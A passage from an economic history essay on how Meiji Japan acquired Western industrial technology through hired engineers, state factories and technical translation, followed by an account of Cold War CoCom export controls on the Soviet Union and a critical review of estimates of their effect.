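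China's Fuzhou yard had also let its foreign technicians go, in 1874, but it then lost touch with new designs. The Japanese kept hiring foreigners for work they could not yet do themselves. When the state built a large steelworks at Yawata around 1900, it bought a German design and paid German engineers to run the plant. The first furnace started in 1901 and broke down repeatedly, because the plant had no coke oven and the iron ore did not suit the furnace. Japanese engineers from an older ironworks, Kamaishi, modified the furnace and its operation, and by 1905 production ran smoothly.

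### Model factories and their sale

The state also opened its own factories in silk reeling, cotton spinning, shipbuilding, mining and arms, but most lost money. The cotton mills had only 2,000 spindles each, too few to be efficient, and they depended on water power, which limited where and when they could run.

In the 1880s the government sold most of these enterprises, apart from the arms works, to private business groups such as Mitsui and Mitsubishi. The low prices had already caused a political scandal in 1881. Ohno thinks the criticism was a little unfair, since many of the plants became profitable only after the new owners had reorganised them and invested more. A factory that loses money every year is worth less than it cost to build. But buyers with good political connections may still have paid too little, and Ohno gives no valuations that would settle this.

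The factories did train Japanese engineers, who learned on the newest machines under foreign supervisors and then took their skills elsewhere. Skilled workers also changed jobs often. A police survey of 1902 found that 30 per cent of men in Tokyo's mechanical factories left within a year. This turnover annoyed employers but spread technical skills quickly.

Private investors also learned from the state's mistakes. In 1883 the banker Shibusawa Eiichi opened Osaka Spinning with 10,500 spindles, five times as many as a state mill, and a steam engine that let it run day and night. Its chief engineer, Yamanobe Takeo, had studied the textile industry in Britain at Shibusawa's request. The mill was profitable from the start, and others copied it.

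Nobody has measured whether the training and the example were worth the losses. Juhász and Steinwender (2023), in *Industrial Policy and the Great Divergence*, a review of nineteenth-century industrial policy, note that economists have mostly studied softer measures such as railways and schooling and neglected state ownership.

### What Japan kept out

The clearest restriction was the government's ban on direct foreign investment, which lasted until the revised treaties of 1899. Foreigners had to live in designated settlements and could normally travel only about 40 kilometres from them, so they depended on Japanese merchants to buy silk and tea in the countryside and to sell British cloth there. Officials took particular care to keep mines, railways and shipyards out of foreign ownership.

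These rules worked. Ohno cites an estimate that direct investment supplied only 0.7 per cent of the foreign capital that entered Japan in the Meiji period. Most of the rest came from bonds, which gave lenders interest but no control. Japanese firms got their technology by hiring advisers and buying machines, which they took apart and copied until the treaty revisions made copying illegal.

The ban on foreign investment also had a drawback, though nobody has measured it. Once foreign firms could invest, American companies brought in much of the technology for telephones, light bulbs and electrical machinery. An earlier opening might have brought some of it sooner, but perhaps under foreign owners.

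Western political ideas met more resistance than machines did. In 1874 a group of scholars started *Meiroku Zasshi*, a journal whose topics ranged from tariffs to religion. The government closed it in November 1875 under tightened controls on speech.

The Japanese were open in principle to almost all machinery, but they often changed imported machines to suit a country with little capital and plenty of labour. Small workshops used looms with wooden parts instead of steel ones, and printers adopted Western methods on a small scale before expanding. The economic historian Odaka Konosuke calls the results "hybrid technology". Engineers imported railways and telephones whole because neither had a Japanese predecessor.

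### Technical books in Japanese

In 1870 most people in the world could not have read about modern industry in their own language. Juhász and colleagues counted technical books in 33 languages, using the catalogues of national libraries and a joint catalogue of over 15,000 other libraries. They included books on agriculture, applied science, commerce, industry and technology, but not medicine or pure science. Of the books published by 1870, 84 per cent were in English, French, German or Italian, and 71 were in Arabic.

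Japanese was no better off, as translators had put only eight Western technical books into the language between 1500 and 1860. Dutch learning had been livelier than this count suggests, because the count leaves out medicine and astronomy, the subjects of its best-known works. But Dutch learning had produced very little that a mill owner could use.

One obstacle was that Japanese had no words for steam engines or telegraphs. Spelling out the English words would not have explained them, and readers would have been confused if each translator had invented different ones. Shortly after Perry's arrival, the shogunate founded an Institute of Barbarian Books to work on dictionaries. Its translators built new terms from Chinese characters that every educated reader knew, much as English builds them from Greek. The word for telegraph, *denshin*, combines the characters for "electric" and "message".

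The institute published its first English–Japanese dictionary in 1862, in only 200 copies, and a larger printing followed in 1866. A much bigger dictionary with more technical terms appeared in 1871. About 100 new words a year entered written Japanese before the 1860s, around 500 after the first dictionaries, and more than 1,000 after 1871. Some of this increase may only reflect the growth of printing, because lexicographers date a word by its first appearance in a surviving text. But the American expedition had brought a working locomotive and a telegraph to Japan in 1854, and the number of new words hardly changed for several years afterwards.

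A lack of translators slowed the founding of Japan's first cotton-spinning mill. The lord of Satsuma, in the far south-west, had an English book on cotton spinning but nobody who could translate it into Japanese. His adviser Ishikawa Masatatsu could read Dutch, so the lord sent the book to Nagasaki, where translating it into Dutch took a year. The mill opened in 1867, eleven years after the lord had hired Ishikawa.

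After 1870 the number of technical books in Japanese doubled every eight years, compared with every 44 years before. The national library held 706 of these books in 1880 and 2,823 in 1890, more than had existed in 1870 in any European language except English and French. By 1900 translators had produced 608 technical books, so Japanese authors must have written most of the rest.

Juhász and colleagues found that 74 per cent of the people they could identify as translators of technical books between 1870 and 1885 were government employees. The true share may be higher, because biographical dictionaries don't list every job a person held. They explain the high share by arguing that the market produced too few translations, since a private publisher who paid for a difficult one could not stop a rival from paraphrasing it. This is a good reason for the state to step in, but the 74 per cent figure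 is weaker evidence that it did. The government employed many of the people who knew foreign languages, and some of them may have translated books on their own account.

The Jiangnan Arsenal's translators in Shanghai had been doing the same kind of work since the 1860s, but Japan's effort was larger and better funded. By 1884 Japan collected about eight times as much tax per person as China did. In 1880 it spent 11 per cent of its budget on education.

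### Measuring what an industry could learn

If books mattered, Japan's exports should have grown fastest in the industries that could learn most from them. Juhász and colleagues measured how much each industry could learn using *British Patent Relevance*. They avoided a measure based on which books the Japanese chose to translate, since translators may have favoured industries that were already doing well.

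They began with short summaries of all British patents from 1780 to 1852, and with 460 English-language manuals, mostly from the middle of the century, that explained how to run a particular trade. For each industry they counted how often each word and each pair of adjacent words appeared in its manuals. They did the same for the patents, giving less weight to words that turn up everywhere. Each set of texts thus became a long list of numbers, or vector. The relevance of the patents to industry $k$ is the cosine similarity of the two vectors:

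$$R_k = \frac{P \cdot M_k}{\lVert P \rVert \, \lVert M_k \rVert}$$

Here $P$ is the vector for the patents and $M_k$ the vector for the industry's manuals. The top of the fraction is large when the same words are common in both, and the bottom removes the effect of length.

Suppose the vocabulary had only three words, "spindle", "engine" and "hearth". If the patents use them 3, 2 and 0 times and a spinning manual uses them 4, 1 and 0 times, the numerator is 14, the denominator is $\sqrt{13}\times\sqrt{17} \approx 14.9$, and the score is 0.94. A charcoal manual that uses them 0, 1 and 5 times scores 0.11. Real scores are much lower because the real vocabulary is so large. Textile yarn scored highest, at 0.146, and lead, spices and charcoal were among the lowest, at under 0.01.

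Juhász and colleagues then assembled trade figures for 37 regions and 93 industries at five-year intervals from 1880 to 1910. In simplified form, they estimated

$$g_{ik} = \alpha_i + \beta_J\,(R_k \times J_i) + \beta_O\,(R_k \times O_i) + \varepsilon_{ik}$$

where $g_{ik}$ is the yearly growth of region $i$'s exports in industry $k$ and $\alpha_i$ allows each region its own average growth. $J_i$ is 1 for Japan and 0 elsewhere, and $O_i$ is the reverse. So $\beta_J$ measures how much faster exports grew in Japan's high-relevance industries, and $\beta_O$ measures the same for everyone else.

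### What they found

In Japan, an industry whose relevance was one standard deviation higher had export growth 12 percentage points a year faster. Over 25 years, an industry whose exports grow at 5 per cent a year would multiply them by 3.4, while one growing at 17 per cent would multiply them by about 50. Growth like that is possible when an industry starts from almost nothing, as many of Japan's did.

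Juhász and colleagues also estimated that productivity grew 1.2 percentage points a year faster for the same difference in relevance, which adds up to about a third over 25 years. They inferred productivity from trade patterns, so this estimate relies on the same data and is not an independent check.

The comparisons with other countries serve as a placebo test. If high-relevance industries were simply growing everywhere, the result for Japan would mean little. The table gives the change in yearly export growth that goes with one standard deviation more relevance:

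| Region | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| Japan | +12.1 |
| All other regions together | −3.0 |
| Other regions speaking English, French, German or Italian | +0.8 |
| Other regions speaking none of these | −7.0 |

Juhász and colleagues stress that regions that spoke one of the four languages did about 8 points better than those that did not. But the figure for those regions on their own is close to zero, so they held their position in these industries and did not gain as Japan did. This is understandable, since many had absorbed the new techniques long before 1880. Japan is still the only country where rapid growth in technical books came before rapid growth in the matching exports.

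The second placebo test compares Japan across periods. Between 1875 and 1880, when few technical books were available in Japanese, the high-relevance industries grew more slowly than the others, as they did in most poor regions. When Juhász and colleagues extended the period to 1890, the relationship had almost disappeared, and from 1895 it was strongly positive.

The result holds with later British patents or American ones, which give estimates between 11 and 12 points. It also holds without textiles, without sales to Asia, or after allowing for how much steam power an industry used.

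The composition of Japan's total exports changed at about the same time. In 1883 manufactures made up about a fifth of them, close to the average since 1868. By 1896 the share had tripled, and it stayed near 60 per cent until the Second World War. No other region in the data had a comparable rise. The exact level depends on how silk, the country's largest export, is classified. *Why did Countries Adopt the Gold Standard?* (Mitchener, Shizume and Weidenmier, 2008) reports that silk products made up 41 per cent of exports in 1893–97, and tea, rice and matches another 27 per cent. The 60 per cent figure must therefore include much of the silk, though Ohno counts raw silk as a primary product.

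The study has weaknesses. Relevance explains only about 11 per cent of the variation in growth across Japanese industries. More importantly, the measure does not record whether anyone translated or read a book about an industry. Anything that helped Japan use British techniques in the 1890s would produce the same pattern, including foreign teachers and engineers trained abroad. The engineering college in Tokyo taught in English, from British textbooks. Juhász and colleagues cite some of the best evidence on Japanese mills, which shows that those with a college-educated engineer were more productive in the 1890s. Such an engineer could have managed without a translation. The translations probably mattered more to the men under him. Large mills ran schools for their male workers, using Japanese versions of catalogues and instructions from Platt Brothers, a British machine maker.

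The number of readers also matters to the argument, and Juhász and colleagues overstate it. They write that most young Japanese men could have read technical books by the 1880s, citing a 1909 army test in which over 90 per cent of recruits in nearly every prefecture could write a formal letter. But those recruits had gone to school in the 1890s, and in 1879 only 58 per cent of boys were attending.

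Technical books alone are not enough to raise incomes. China had about 1,000 in 1950 and more than 30,000 by the early 1960s, but after the disaster of the Great Leap Forward, its average income in 1961 was barely higher than in 1950.

### Other explanations for the take-off

The treaties forced nearly free trade on Japan, which let in cheap machines, but manufactures' share of the country's exports did not rise for about 25 years afterwards. Railways and modern banks also do not easily explain Japan's industrialisation, because many poor countries acquired them without industrialising. Juhász and colleagues add that careful studies of both in Japan have not found large benefits.

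The land tax of 1873 is better seen as part of this explanation than as a rival to it. It paid for the schools, foreign teachers and translators, so without it the programme would have been much smaller. It was also partly a product of translation, since Kanda Takahira, one of the officials behind it, had translated a Western book on economics.

A well-known test of the Meiji reforms, *Institutions, Reforms, and Country Risk* (Sussman and Yafeh, 2000), examined the extra interest that investors in London demanded on Japanese government bonds between 1870 and 1914. Most of the new institutions, including the Bank of Japan and the constitution, produced no immediate response. Joining the gold standard in 1897 did lower the perceived risk, as did the victory over Russia in 1905. However, Japan joined after the jump in manufactured exports, so the gold standard cannot have caused that jump.

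Even that exception is disputed. Mitchener and colleagues, using a fuller set of bonds, found that Japan's borrowing costs did not fall after 1897 in London or Tokyo, though its trade did increase. In any case, bond prices reflect whether lenders expected repayment. A law on schools or patents could help industry greatly over twenty years without changing that expectation in the month it passed.

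The fall in the value of silver is a more serious alternative explanation. Until 1897 the yen was tied to silver, which was losing value against gold, so Japanese goods became cheaper abroad. Shibusawa noted in 1895 that exports to gold-standard countries had grown by more than 260 per cent since 1878, while imports from them had grown by only 70 per cent. A falling currency would have helped all exports, but it may have helped most where Japan competed with British manufactures, which are the industries with high patent relevance. But China was also on silver, and its exports did not change in the same way.

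The timing also fits a change in finance. The Bank of Japan opened in 1882, the government ended a long inflation in the next few years, and a boom in new joint-stock companies followed in the late 1880s, especially in cotton mills and railways. Modern mills needed far more capital than workshops did, so easier finance would also have favoured the industries that used British techniques. Juhász and colleagues argue that most of the major reforms were in place by 1875, too early to explain the take-off, but the change in finance came later.

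There is good evidence that Japan's gains were concentrated where there was most to learn from the West, and that few other countries achieved the same pattern. The evidence is weaker on how much books contributed to those gains. Juhász and Steinwender still consider it an open question how much of nineteenth-century industrialisation was due to government policy of any kind.

### The mills of 1910

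Cotton mills allow a more direct comparison, because mills in different countries used much the same machines. Japan had hardly any modern mills in 1870. By 1910, its spinning mills produced 96 per cent as much per unit of capital as British ones, and its weaving mills 98 per cent, according to figures that Juhász and colleagues take from the economic historian Gregory Clark. The Chinese figures were 79 per cent for spinning and 66 per cent for weaving.

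Clark (1987), in *Why Isn't the Whole World Developed?*, calculated that one mill hand in New England did as much work as 1.5 British workers or nearly 6 Japanese, Indian or Chinese ones. A British worker therefore did nearly four times as much as a Japanese one. Clark rules out differences in technology, management and training, and concludes that local culture determined how hard people worked. That conclusion is less secure than the figures because he reaches it by eliminating other causes.

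Japanese mills matched British ones by using many more people to run the same machines, which made sense while wages were low. Their advantage over Chinese mills was that they got more out of their machinery, since workers in the two countries produced about the same amount. Chinese owners also had less time to learn, because their government had restricted private factories until 1895.

### Who paid

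Farmers paid for much of the programme. The old land tax had taken a share of the harvest, but the new one took 3 per cent of the land's assessed value, payable in money. Rising prices in the late 1870s made the tax easier to pay, and farmers prospered. In the early 1880s the government forced prices down, so the tax took a larger share of farmers' income and many lost their land.

The samurai lost their stipends and the right to wear swords. The government compensated them with bonds, but inflation soon greatly reduced their value. In 1877 Saigō Takamori, a leader of the revolution of 1868, led a rebellion of discontented samurai in Kyushu. The army put it down, and the government printed money to pay for the campaign, so prices had to come down a few years later, which was painful.

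Many mill workers were young women from the countryside who often worked in hard conditions. Women in textiles, farming and domestic service earned about 55 to 65 per cent of men's wages.

Japan's modernisation also harmed people in other countries. After the war of 1894–95, China paid Japan an indemnity of about four times Japan's annual budget, and Japan spent 84 per cent of it on its army and navy. Japan had imposed an unequal treaty on Korea, like those Western powers had imposed on Japan, and it annexed the country in 1910.

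## Western technology denial in the Cold War, 1949 to 1994

Meiji Japan could buy almost any machine it could pay for, but the Soviet Union could not, because the United States and its allies spent 45 years trying to deny it advanced technology. Their export controls made Western technology slower and more expensive for Soviet industry to get, but seldom kept it out altogether. Nobody has established how many years the controls added to the Soviet lag, and the figures people usually quote do not measure this.

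### How CoCom worked

The allies coordinated these controls through CoCom, whose members were the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan. Spain and Australia joined in the 1980s, bringing membership to 17. CoCom had no founding treaty, and *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025) describes it as a "gentlemen's agreement", which suited governments that did not want to advertise their discrimination against communist countries. Delegates met in Paris to agree lists of restricted goods, such as computers, telecommunications systems and metalworking machinery. Each government then granted or refused export licences to its own firms.

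A member that wanted to sell a listed item could ask the others for an exception. It had to show that the item no longer mattered militarily or that the buyer was unlikely to put it to military use. This worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when the lists were fairly narrow. During the détente of the 1970s, exceptions ran into the thousands each year, and the United States asked for many of them.

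In one such case the Nixon administration let an American company, Bryant Grinder, sell the Soviets machines for making tiny, very precise ball bearings for the gyroscopes that guide missiles. CIA analysts discussed such purchases in an April 1982 report, reprinted in the Congressional Research Service's *Technology Transfer and National Security Issues* (1982). They thought that Soviet factories could eventually have made good enough bearings on their own machines by throwing away an unusually large share of their output. The American machines let the factories make such bearings sooner and in volume. Several other countries sold similar but slower machines, a few of which would have met the missile designers' needs.

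CoCom could not punish a member that broke its rules. *The Cold War History of Export Controls* (Galeev and Sastry) reports that only the United States controlled re-exports as well as exports. It claimed the right to license the resale of American goods anywhere in the world, and of foreign goods that contained American parts or technology. Its allies thought this infringed their sovereignty.

### Stricter rules for China

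During the Korean War, CoCom's members began to restrict exports to China more tightly than exports to the Soviet Union. A working group called ChinCom administered the extra restrictions, known as the "China differential". *Computers for China* (Gong, 2025) describes how the members dropped the differential in 1957 and introduced a new one in 1969. To hinder China's nuclear weapons programme, they stopped processing licences for China for 42 items, while simplifying licences for the Soviet Union.

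Britain and Japan were building up computer industries and wanted customers. In 1968 the US delegation argued that nobody should sell China any computer on CoCom's list. Japan told the State Department that it could not accept stricter controls, and Britain proposed lifting controls on computers that were not meant for weapons or space exploration. In 1972 a Japanese computer firm suggested that the prime minister, Tanaka Kakuei, take computers to Beijing as a gift. His government liked the idea but could not get CoCom's approval.

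By then President Nixon had lifted the separate American embargo on China, and CoCom's members abolished ChinCom in January 1972. By March 1975 they had removed every item from the differential except computers. China still had nuclear weapons, but the United States now wanted better relations with it, and the allies wanted to sell to it. Gong argues that CoCom's members, who had created it to restrict trade, came to use it to bargain over how to expand trade.

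### From products to know-how

In the mid-1970s American officials began to doubt that lists of products were the right way to protect a technological lead. A foreign factory that learns to design and make computers can produce thousands of them, instead of having only the one it bought. The Bucy Report, written for the Pentagon in 1976, defined technology as the "specific know-how" required to define, design and manufacture a product. The Pentagon then drew up a Military Critical Technologies List covering fifteen broad fields, including software, sensors and advanced optics.

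This approach made sense in theory but was hard to apply. An official can ask whether a computer will go to a bank or a missile factory, but the skill of making computers has both civilian and military uses. The Bucy Report favoured controlling ordinary commercial computers, because their widespread use would improve the Soviets' "cultural preparedness" to exploit advanced technology. American controls therefore expanded, and after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 the United States pressed its allies to restrict even personal computers.

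Later evidence about what the Soviets were collecting supported only part of the Bucy Report's argument. The Office of the Secretary of Defense published much of this evidence in *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985). Most Soviet requests for manufacturing technology were for hardware alone, because engineers could copy a machine's design or use the machine directly on a production line. The Pentagon concluded that protecting dual-use products mattered as much as protecting know-how.

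### The Soviet shopping list

Much of what the West learned about Soviet collection of foreign technology came from an engineer inside Directorate T, the KGB branch that acquired it. French intelligence obtained his documents and gave him the code name Farewell.

The KGB founded Directorate T in 1963. The Office of the Secretary of Defense estimated that it had about 1,000 officers, nearly 300 of them abroad, usually under cover as science attachés or trade officials. Lind and Mastanduno write that about 1,000 KGB agents worldwide were stealing technology, but that number seems to include the staff at home. Soviet military intelligence, the GRU, had about 1,500 officers abroad. For several defence industries, it probably met at least twice as many requests as the KGB did.

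Design bureaus in 12 Soviet defence industries told the Military Industrial Commission which Western items they wanted. The commission approved requests, set aside money for them and assigned them to the KGB, the GRU, the trade ministry or the East European intelligence services. One request from the mid-1970s asked the KGB for technical documents on IBM's 370 series of computers. Another, from the early 1980s, was for an American machine that tested memory chips. Collectors obtained one, and engineers copied its design, which saved several hundred man-years of work. By the early 1980s the commission was issuing more than 3,500 requests a year, and collectors were fulfilling about a third of them.

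Export controls could not reach much of this material. The collectors sent home about 100,000 documents a year, about 90 per cent of them unclassified. They included published NASA technical studies and papers from scientific conferences.

A separate programme bought machinery in bulk for Soviet production lines, often through front companies. Richard Mueller, a West German who at one time ran more than 75 firms in six countries, delivered computers and chip-making equipment worth tens of millions of dollars between 1978 and 1983. In late 1983 his front companies in South Africa and West Germany ordered seven large VAX computers from the American firm Digital Equipment, but Swedish and West German officials seized much of the shipment on its way east. The press report *Stolen U.S. Technology Boosts Soviet Strength, Report Says* describes testimony that Soviet agents also set up a company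 in the United States that sent home chip-making equipment worth $10 million. The Pentagon counted more than 2,500 major pieces of Western chip-making equipment that reached the Soviet Union between the early 1970s and the early 1980s, some of them legally.

### The Toshiba–Kongsberg machines

In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a Japanese firm, and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned one, committed the best-known violation of CoCom's rules. Without using a front company, they sold the Soviets advanced computer-controlled milling machines, which a Leningrad shipyard used to make submarine propellers. More accurately shaped propellers make submarines quieter and so harder to track.

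The sellers got their licences by describing the goods falsely. Galeev and Sastry report that Norway's trade ministry listed the equipment as spare parts for a civilian plant, while Japan's recorded the machines as an older model that CoCom did not control. The suppliers kept updating the software at the Soviet site until 1984. Toshiba had turned down earlier Soviet approaches but changed its mind after learning that French firms were selling similar machines, also in breach of the rules.

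American intelligence analysts traced the quieter propellers to these sales in 1987, and the United States imposed sanctions on both companies. The sale was worth $17 million, and members of Congress put the damage at $30 billion. But Merton, in *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today*, points out that most of that sum came from an exaggerated claim that the United States would have to replace its entire fleet of nuclear submarines. The Soviet navy also had other help. A 1985 Pentagon list of Soviet acquisitions includes an acoustic analyser that the GRU had obtained to make submarines quieter.

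### The estimates and who made them

Officials and scholars produced several estimates of the West's technological lead and of Soviet success in closing it. Nearly all the officials worked for agencies that had something to gain from the results.

| Estimate | Who made it | Their interest |
|---|---|---|
| Controls contributed to a US lead of two to five years in electronics (1978) | Maurice Mountain, who directed the Pentagon's export control work | Showing that the controls worked |
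| The embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military power (1981) | Philip Hanson, an economist who studied Soviet trade | None obvious |
| Intelligence operations supplied some 75 per cent of the militarily significant Western technology that the Soviets had (1982) | John McMahon, deputy director of the CIA | Support for counter-espionage and stricter enforcement |
| The Western lead in microelectronics fell from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 (1985) | The Pentagon | Stricter controls, and a say over licences |
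| The Soviet chip industry was eight to nine years behind, with controls "possibly" a factor (1986) | CIA analysts | No controls of their own to defend |

Mountain's figure is an experienced official's judgement of the whole lead. Other things also contributed to that lead, so the controls could have added at most two to five years, and may have added much less.

McMahon's 75 per cent is a share of the technology that got through, so it doesn't measure how much the controls kept out. It includes information that Soviet officers collected openly, as well as what McMahon called "typical James Bond operations". The share also depends on which requests are counted. In the Pentagon's later figures, intelligence services met 60 to 70 per cent of all the requests that the Soviets fulfilled, but about 90 per cent of the fulfilled requests that the Soviets thought most important.

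The most striking claim is that the lead fell from 10–12 years to 4–6. Lind and Mastanduno write that the Pentagon calculated this from the Farewell documents. The Pentagon's paper attributes the change to the 2,500 pieces of chip-making equipment, but shows no calculation. For the lead to shrink from about 11 years to about 5 in a decade, Soviet industry had to make 16 years' worth of progress in ten. That is possible for a country that is importing whole production lines. But only a year later, the CIA estimated the lead at eight to nine years. The two agencies may have been measuring different things, such as the best chip a Soviet laboratory could make and the ordinary output of Soviet factories. If they were measuring the same thing, the CIA's estimate implies that the Soviet gain was less than half as large as the Pentagon claimed.

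The Soviets also recorded how much each Western item had saved them in research costs. These savings came to about 1.4 billion roubles between 1976 and 1980, although Soviet managers had reason to exaggerate them. Over the same five years, the Military Industrial Commission set aside about 2.5 billion roubles for purchases. The comparison is rough, because the commission did not spend all of this money and the savings cover only some of the items, but it suggests that the programme was less of a bargain than the Pentagon's account implies.

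The strongest evidence that the controls had some effect is that Soviet collectors fulfilled only a third of requests for Western technology each year. The Pentagon treated this as a sign that Western security measures were working, but the collectors kept pursuing the rest. If every outstanding request had a one in three chance of success each year, more than half would succeed within two years and 70 per cent within three. At that rate, the controls would have delayed most acquisitions rather than prevented them, though for some weapons the delay was valuable.

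The US National Academies' 1987 report *An Assessment of U.S. National Security Export Controls* cites intelligence estimates that the Soviets paid at least twice the market price for dual-use technology they acquired illegally. About 70 per cent of the Western items they sought and obtained were under some kind of control, and this share was the same in 1981–85 as in 1976–80, when controls were looser. One would expect the share to fall if tighter controls were keeping such items out, though the lists of controlled items had also grown. The panel that wrote the report concluded that the controls made it harder and more expensive for the Soviets to acquire Western technology but rarely stopped them.

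The CIA's economists were even more sceptical. One of them, James Noren, wrote in 2001 that the agency had been "consistently bearish" about export controls, because other Western countries often did not join in and the Soviets could usually find substitutes within their own bloc. Merton adds that Congress's Office of Technology Assessment found in 1979 that most observers thought Western technology had helped the Soviet military but disagreed about how much.

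The Pentagon used proof that Soviet spies were getting what they wanted to argue for stricter controls. Officials could also have used it to argue for the opposite policy, since it showed that the existing controls were failing. Hanson had less reason than the officials to favour either side, but he published his view before the Pentagon released most of what it knew about Soviet collection.

### Controls or the Soviet economy?

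The Soviet Union might have lagged behind because the West withheld technology, or because Soviet industry made poor use of what it got. The absorption equation given earlier helps to show how the two combine. Suppose that $T$ in that equation is the product of $a$, the country's access to foreign technology, and $b$, its ability to absorb it. With $\rho$ still the speed of diffusion, the lag in years is then

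$$\text{lag} = \frac{1}{\rho\,a\,b}$$

Export controls lower $a$. If a country would be eight years behind without controls, cutting its access by a fifth increases its lag to ten years. A country that absorbs technology well, and would be only two years behind without controls, falls back by only another half a year. The same controls therefore do more harm to a country that is already bad at using technology. Nobody has measured $a$ or $b$ for the Soviet Union, but it is a mistake to treat the two explanations as rivals, because the effect of controls depends on how well a country absorbs technology.

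Computers are the best case for comparison because both sides considered them vital and CoCom controlled them from 1958. Cappiello (2010), in *Minding the Gap*, writes that Soviet computing was a real challenge to the West in the late 1950s. Soviet scientists designed good machines, but Soviet industry struggled to produce them in quantity. By the mid-1960s, Western computers were far better.

In 1967 the Soviet leadership decided to import and copy Western computers and to abandon much of its own research. From 1969 the Soviets and their East European allies developed the Ryad family of computers, modelled on IBM's 360 and 370 series. IBM had announced the 360 in 1964, so the programme started from a five-year-old design.

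In 1982 the CIA thought that copying a proven design had been a sensible choice, because it removed many of the risks and saved a great deal of time and labour. But Mikhail Sulim, a former deputy minister of the Soviet radio industry, later said that "of the two possible paths of development, we chose the wrong one". The historian Chris Miller, whom Lind and Mastanduno cite, argues that copying meant the Soviet Union would stay behind, because the technology had moved on by the time engineers had reproduced a Western plant.

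Soviet engineers copied chips as well. Their KR580IK80A processor was a modified version of Intel's 8080A, and they kept most of the part number. The Office of the Secretary of Defense expected copying to become much harder, because an engineer copying a newer chip would have to trace hundreds of thousands of connections, work out how they fitted together and master the manufacturing steps. The Pentagon therefore thought the gap might widen again, even though its paper warned that it had closed too far.

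Cappiello argues that Western controls and Soviet policy together widened the gap between Soviet and Western computing. American officials relaxed the rules on licensing simple computer production lines to Eastern Europe, and within months the Soviet leadership chose to depend on Western designs. On this view, partial access did more damage than a complete embargo would have, because it tempted the Soviets to dismantle their own research. Her main evidence that the first decision led to the second is their timing, which is weak evidence. She also concedes that Soviet computing was unlikely to catch up on its own.

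Galeev and Sastry found in Soviet archives that a truck factory, military plants, the state tourist agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee might all be trying to get the same IBM computer, and they sometimes outbid one another. Once a factory had a machine, installing it meant stopping production, which put the manager's quota at risk.

The Soviet Union also struggled to use goods that the West sold openly. Xerox sold it 4,000 photocopiers, but a 1975 survey found that many stood idle and that 85 per cent of Soviet design offices still copied drawings by hand on tracing paper. Hanson found that importing Western chemical plants led to continued dependence instead of self-sufficiency. Managers at one factory made a British supplier rewrite the instruction to open a valve so that it told workers to use both hands, how many turns to make (three), and which way to turn.

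A comparison within the Soviet economy also suggests that Western controls were not the main cause of the lag. The controls were aimed mainly at military technology, yet weapons were the Soviet technology closest to Western standards. By 1985 the Pentagon thought that Soviet materials, explosives and sensors for tanks, artillery and missiles were about as good as the West's, or slightly better. The military had first claim on money, equipment and the best engineers, and civilian industry got what was left.

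Poor absorption therefore explains more of the lag than the controls do, at least outside a few fields. Chip-making is probably the main exception. The CIA wrote in 1982 that the Soviets could not have reached their level in microelectronics without Western technology, much of which they had acquired illegally. If so, CoCom would have set them back a long way had its controls not leaked.

### What denial cost the West

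The controls caused their worst dispute among the allies in 1982, over a pipeline that Western European countries were helping the Soviet Union build to bring them Soviet gas. After Poland's communist government declared martial law in December 1981, the United States imposed sanctions on the Soviet Union and then applied them to European firms that used American technology. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister and one of President Reagan's closest allies, said, "We have been deeply wounded by a friend." The French foreign minister warned that the policy might be the beginning of the end of the Atlantic alliance. European governments told their firms to ignore the American rules and carry out their contracts. The embargo had almost no effect on the Soviet Union.

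CoCom's European members had agreed to deny the Soviets military technology, but not to punish them for their actions in Poland. Lind and Mastanduno argue that American officials repeatedly confused the two aims, using controls to reward or punish Soviet conduct and then asking allies to follow.

The American rules on re-exports caused less visible trouble, and most of the burden fell on law-abiding American companies. About 90 per cent of re-export applications, by value, came from American companies and their foreign branches, although they accounted for only 30 to 40 per cent of American exports. Most independent foreign firms either did not know about the rules or ignored them.

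Officials also received far more licence applications than they could examine properly. Applications for individual licences rose from 71,369 in 1981 to 122,606 in 1985. The National Academies panel found that 90 per cent were for exports to non-communist countries, and that two thirds covered items so unimportant that any CoCom member could have shipped them to China without asking the others. Officials spent about as long on these as on the sensitive ones. An American customs officer told the panel that officers spent most of their time "chasing after PCs".

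The panel estimated that because of the controls, American technology firms lost $9.3 billion in sales in 1985 and the economy lost 188,000 jobs, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Battle once again joined over US limits on high-tech exports*. Richard Perle, the assistant secretary of defence whose office oversaw the controls, denounced the report and the panel. The panel's chairman was a former head of the Air Force and its members included Melvin Laird, a former defence secretary, so it was hardly a lobby for exporters. But it also wanted to end the Pentagon's "de facto veto" over technology sales, according to the Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds*.

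The $9.3 billion is a rough figure. The panel itself complained that the government's categories of controlled goods did not match those in its trade statistics, and that until they did, no one could properly calculate how the controls affected exports. Lost sales also overstate lost income, since some of the people and money involved could have gone into other work.

In 1985 the Pentagon published its own estimate of the benefits of export controls. The study began with about 2,000 licence applications, mainly rejected requests to export directly to the Soviet bloc. A group of military and technical experts picked out 79 that involved important technology. They estimated that approving these would have saved the Soviets between $0.5 billion and $1 billion a year for 13 years, and cost the United States and its allies about as much in extra defence spending. The experts did not ask whether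 the Soviets could have obtained the same items elsewhere, or could have used them.

The same study also gave a much larger estimate, that Soviet acquisitions were costing the West $20 billion to $50 billion a year. Supporters of the controls repeated this figure, including the Heritage Foundation in *How Export Controls Defend the National Interest*. The National Academies panel found nothing in the study to support the estimate, and the Pentagon did not supply the underlying data when the panel asked for it.

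The 79 cases are more useful than the sums attached to them. They made up about 4 per cent of the applications, which suggests that most of the benefit came from controlling a few things. The panel recommended concentrating on those rather than abolishing the controls, and according to *NAS Panel Calls for Reform of US Export Controls* it was not proposing to let more technology flow to the East.

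CoCom closed in 1994, after the Soviet Union collapsed. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, began in 1996 and now has 42 participating countries, including Russia. It keeps a common list of sensitive goods but names no target country, and each government decides what to export. When American officials wanted to restrict sales of advanced chips to China, they had to negotiate with their allies one at a time. Lind and Mastanduno think this makes the chip controls even harder to sustain than CoCom's.

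## Technologies that states held back at home, 1950s to 2020s

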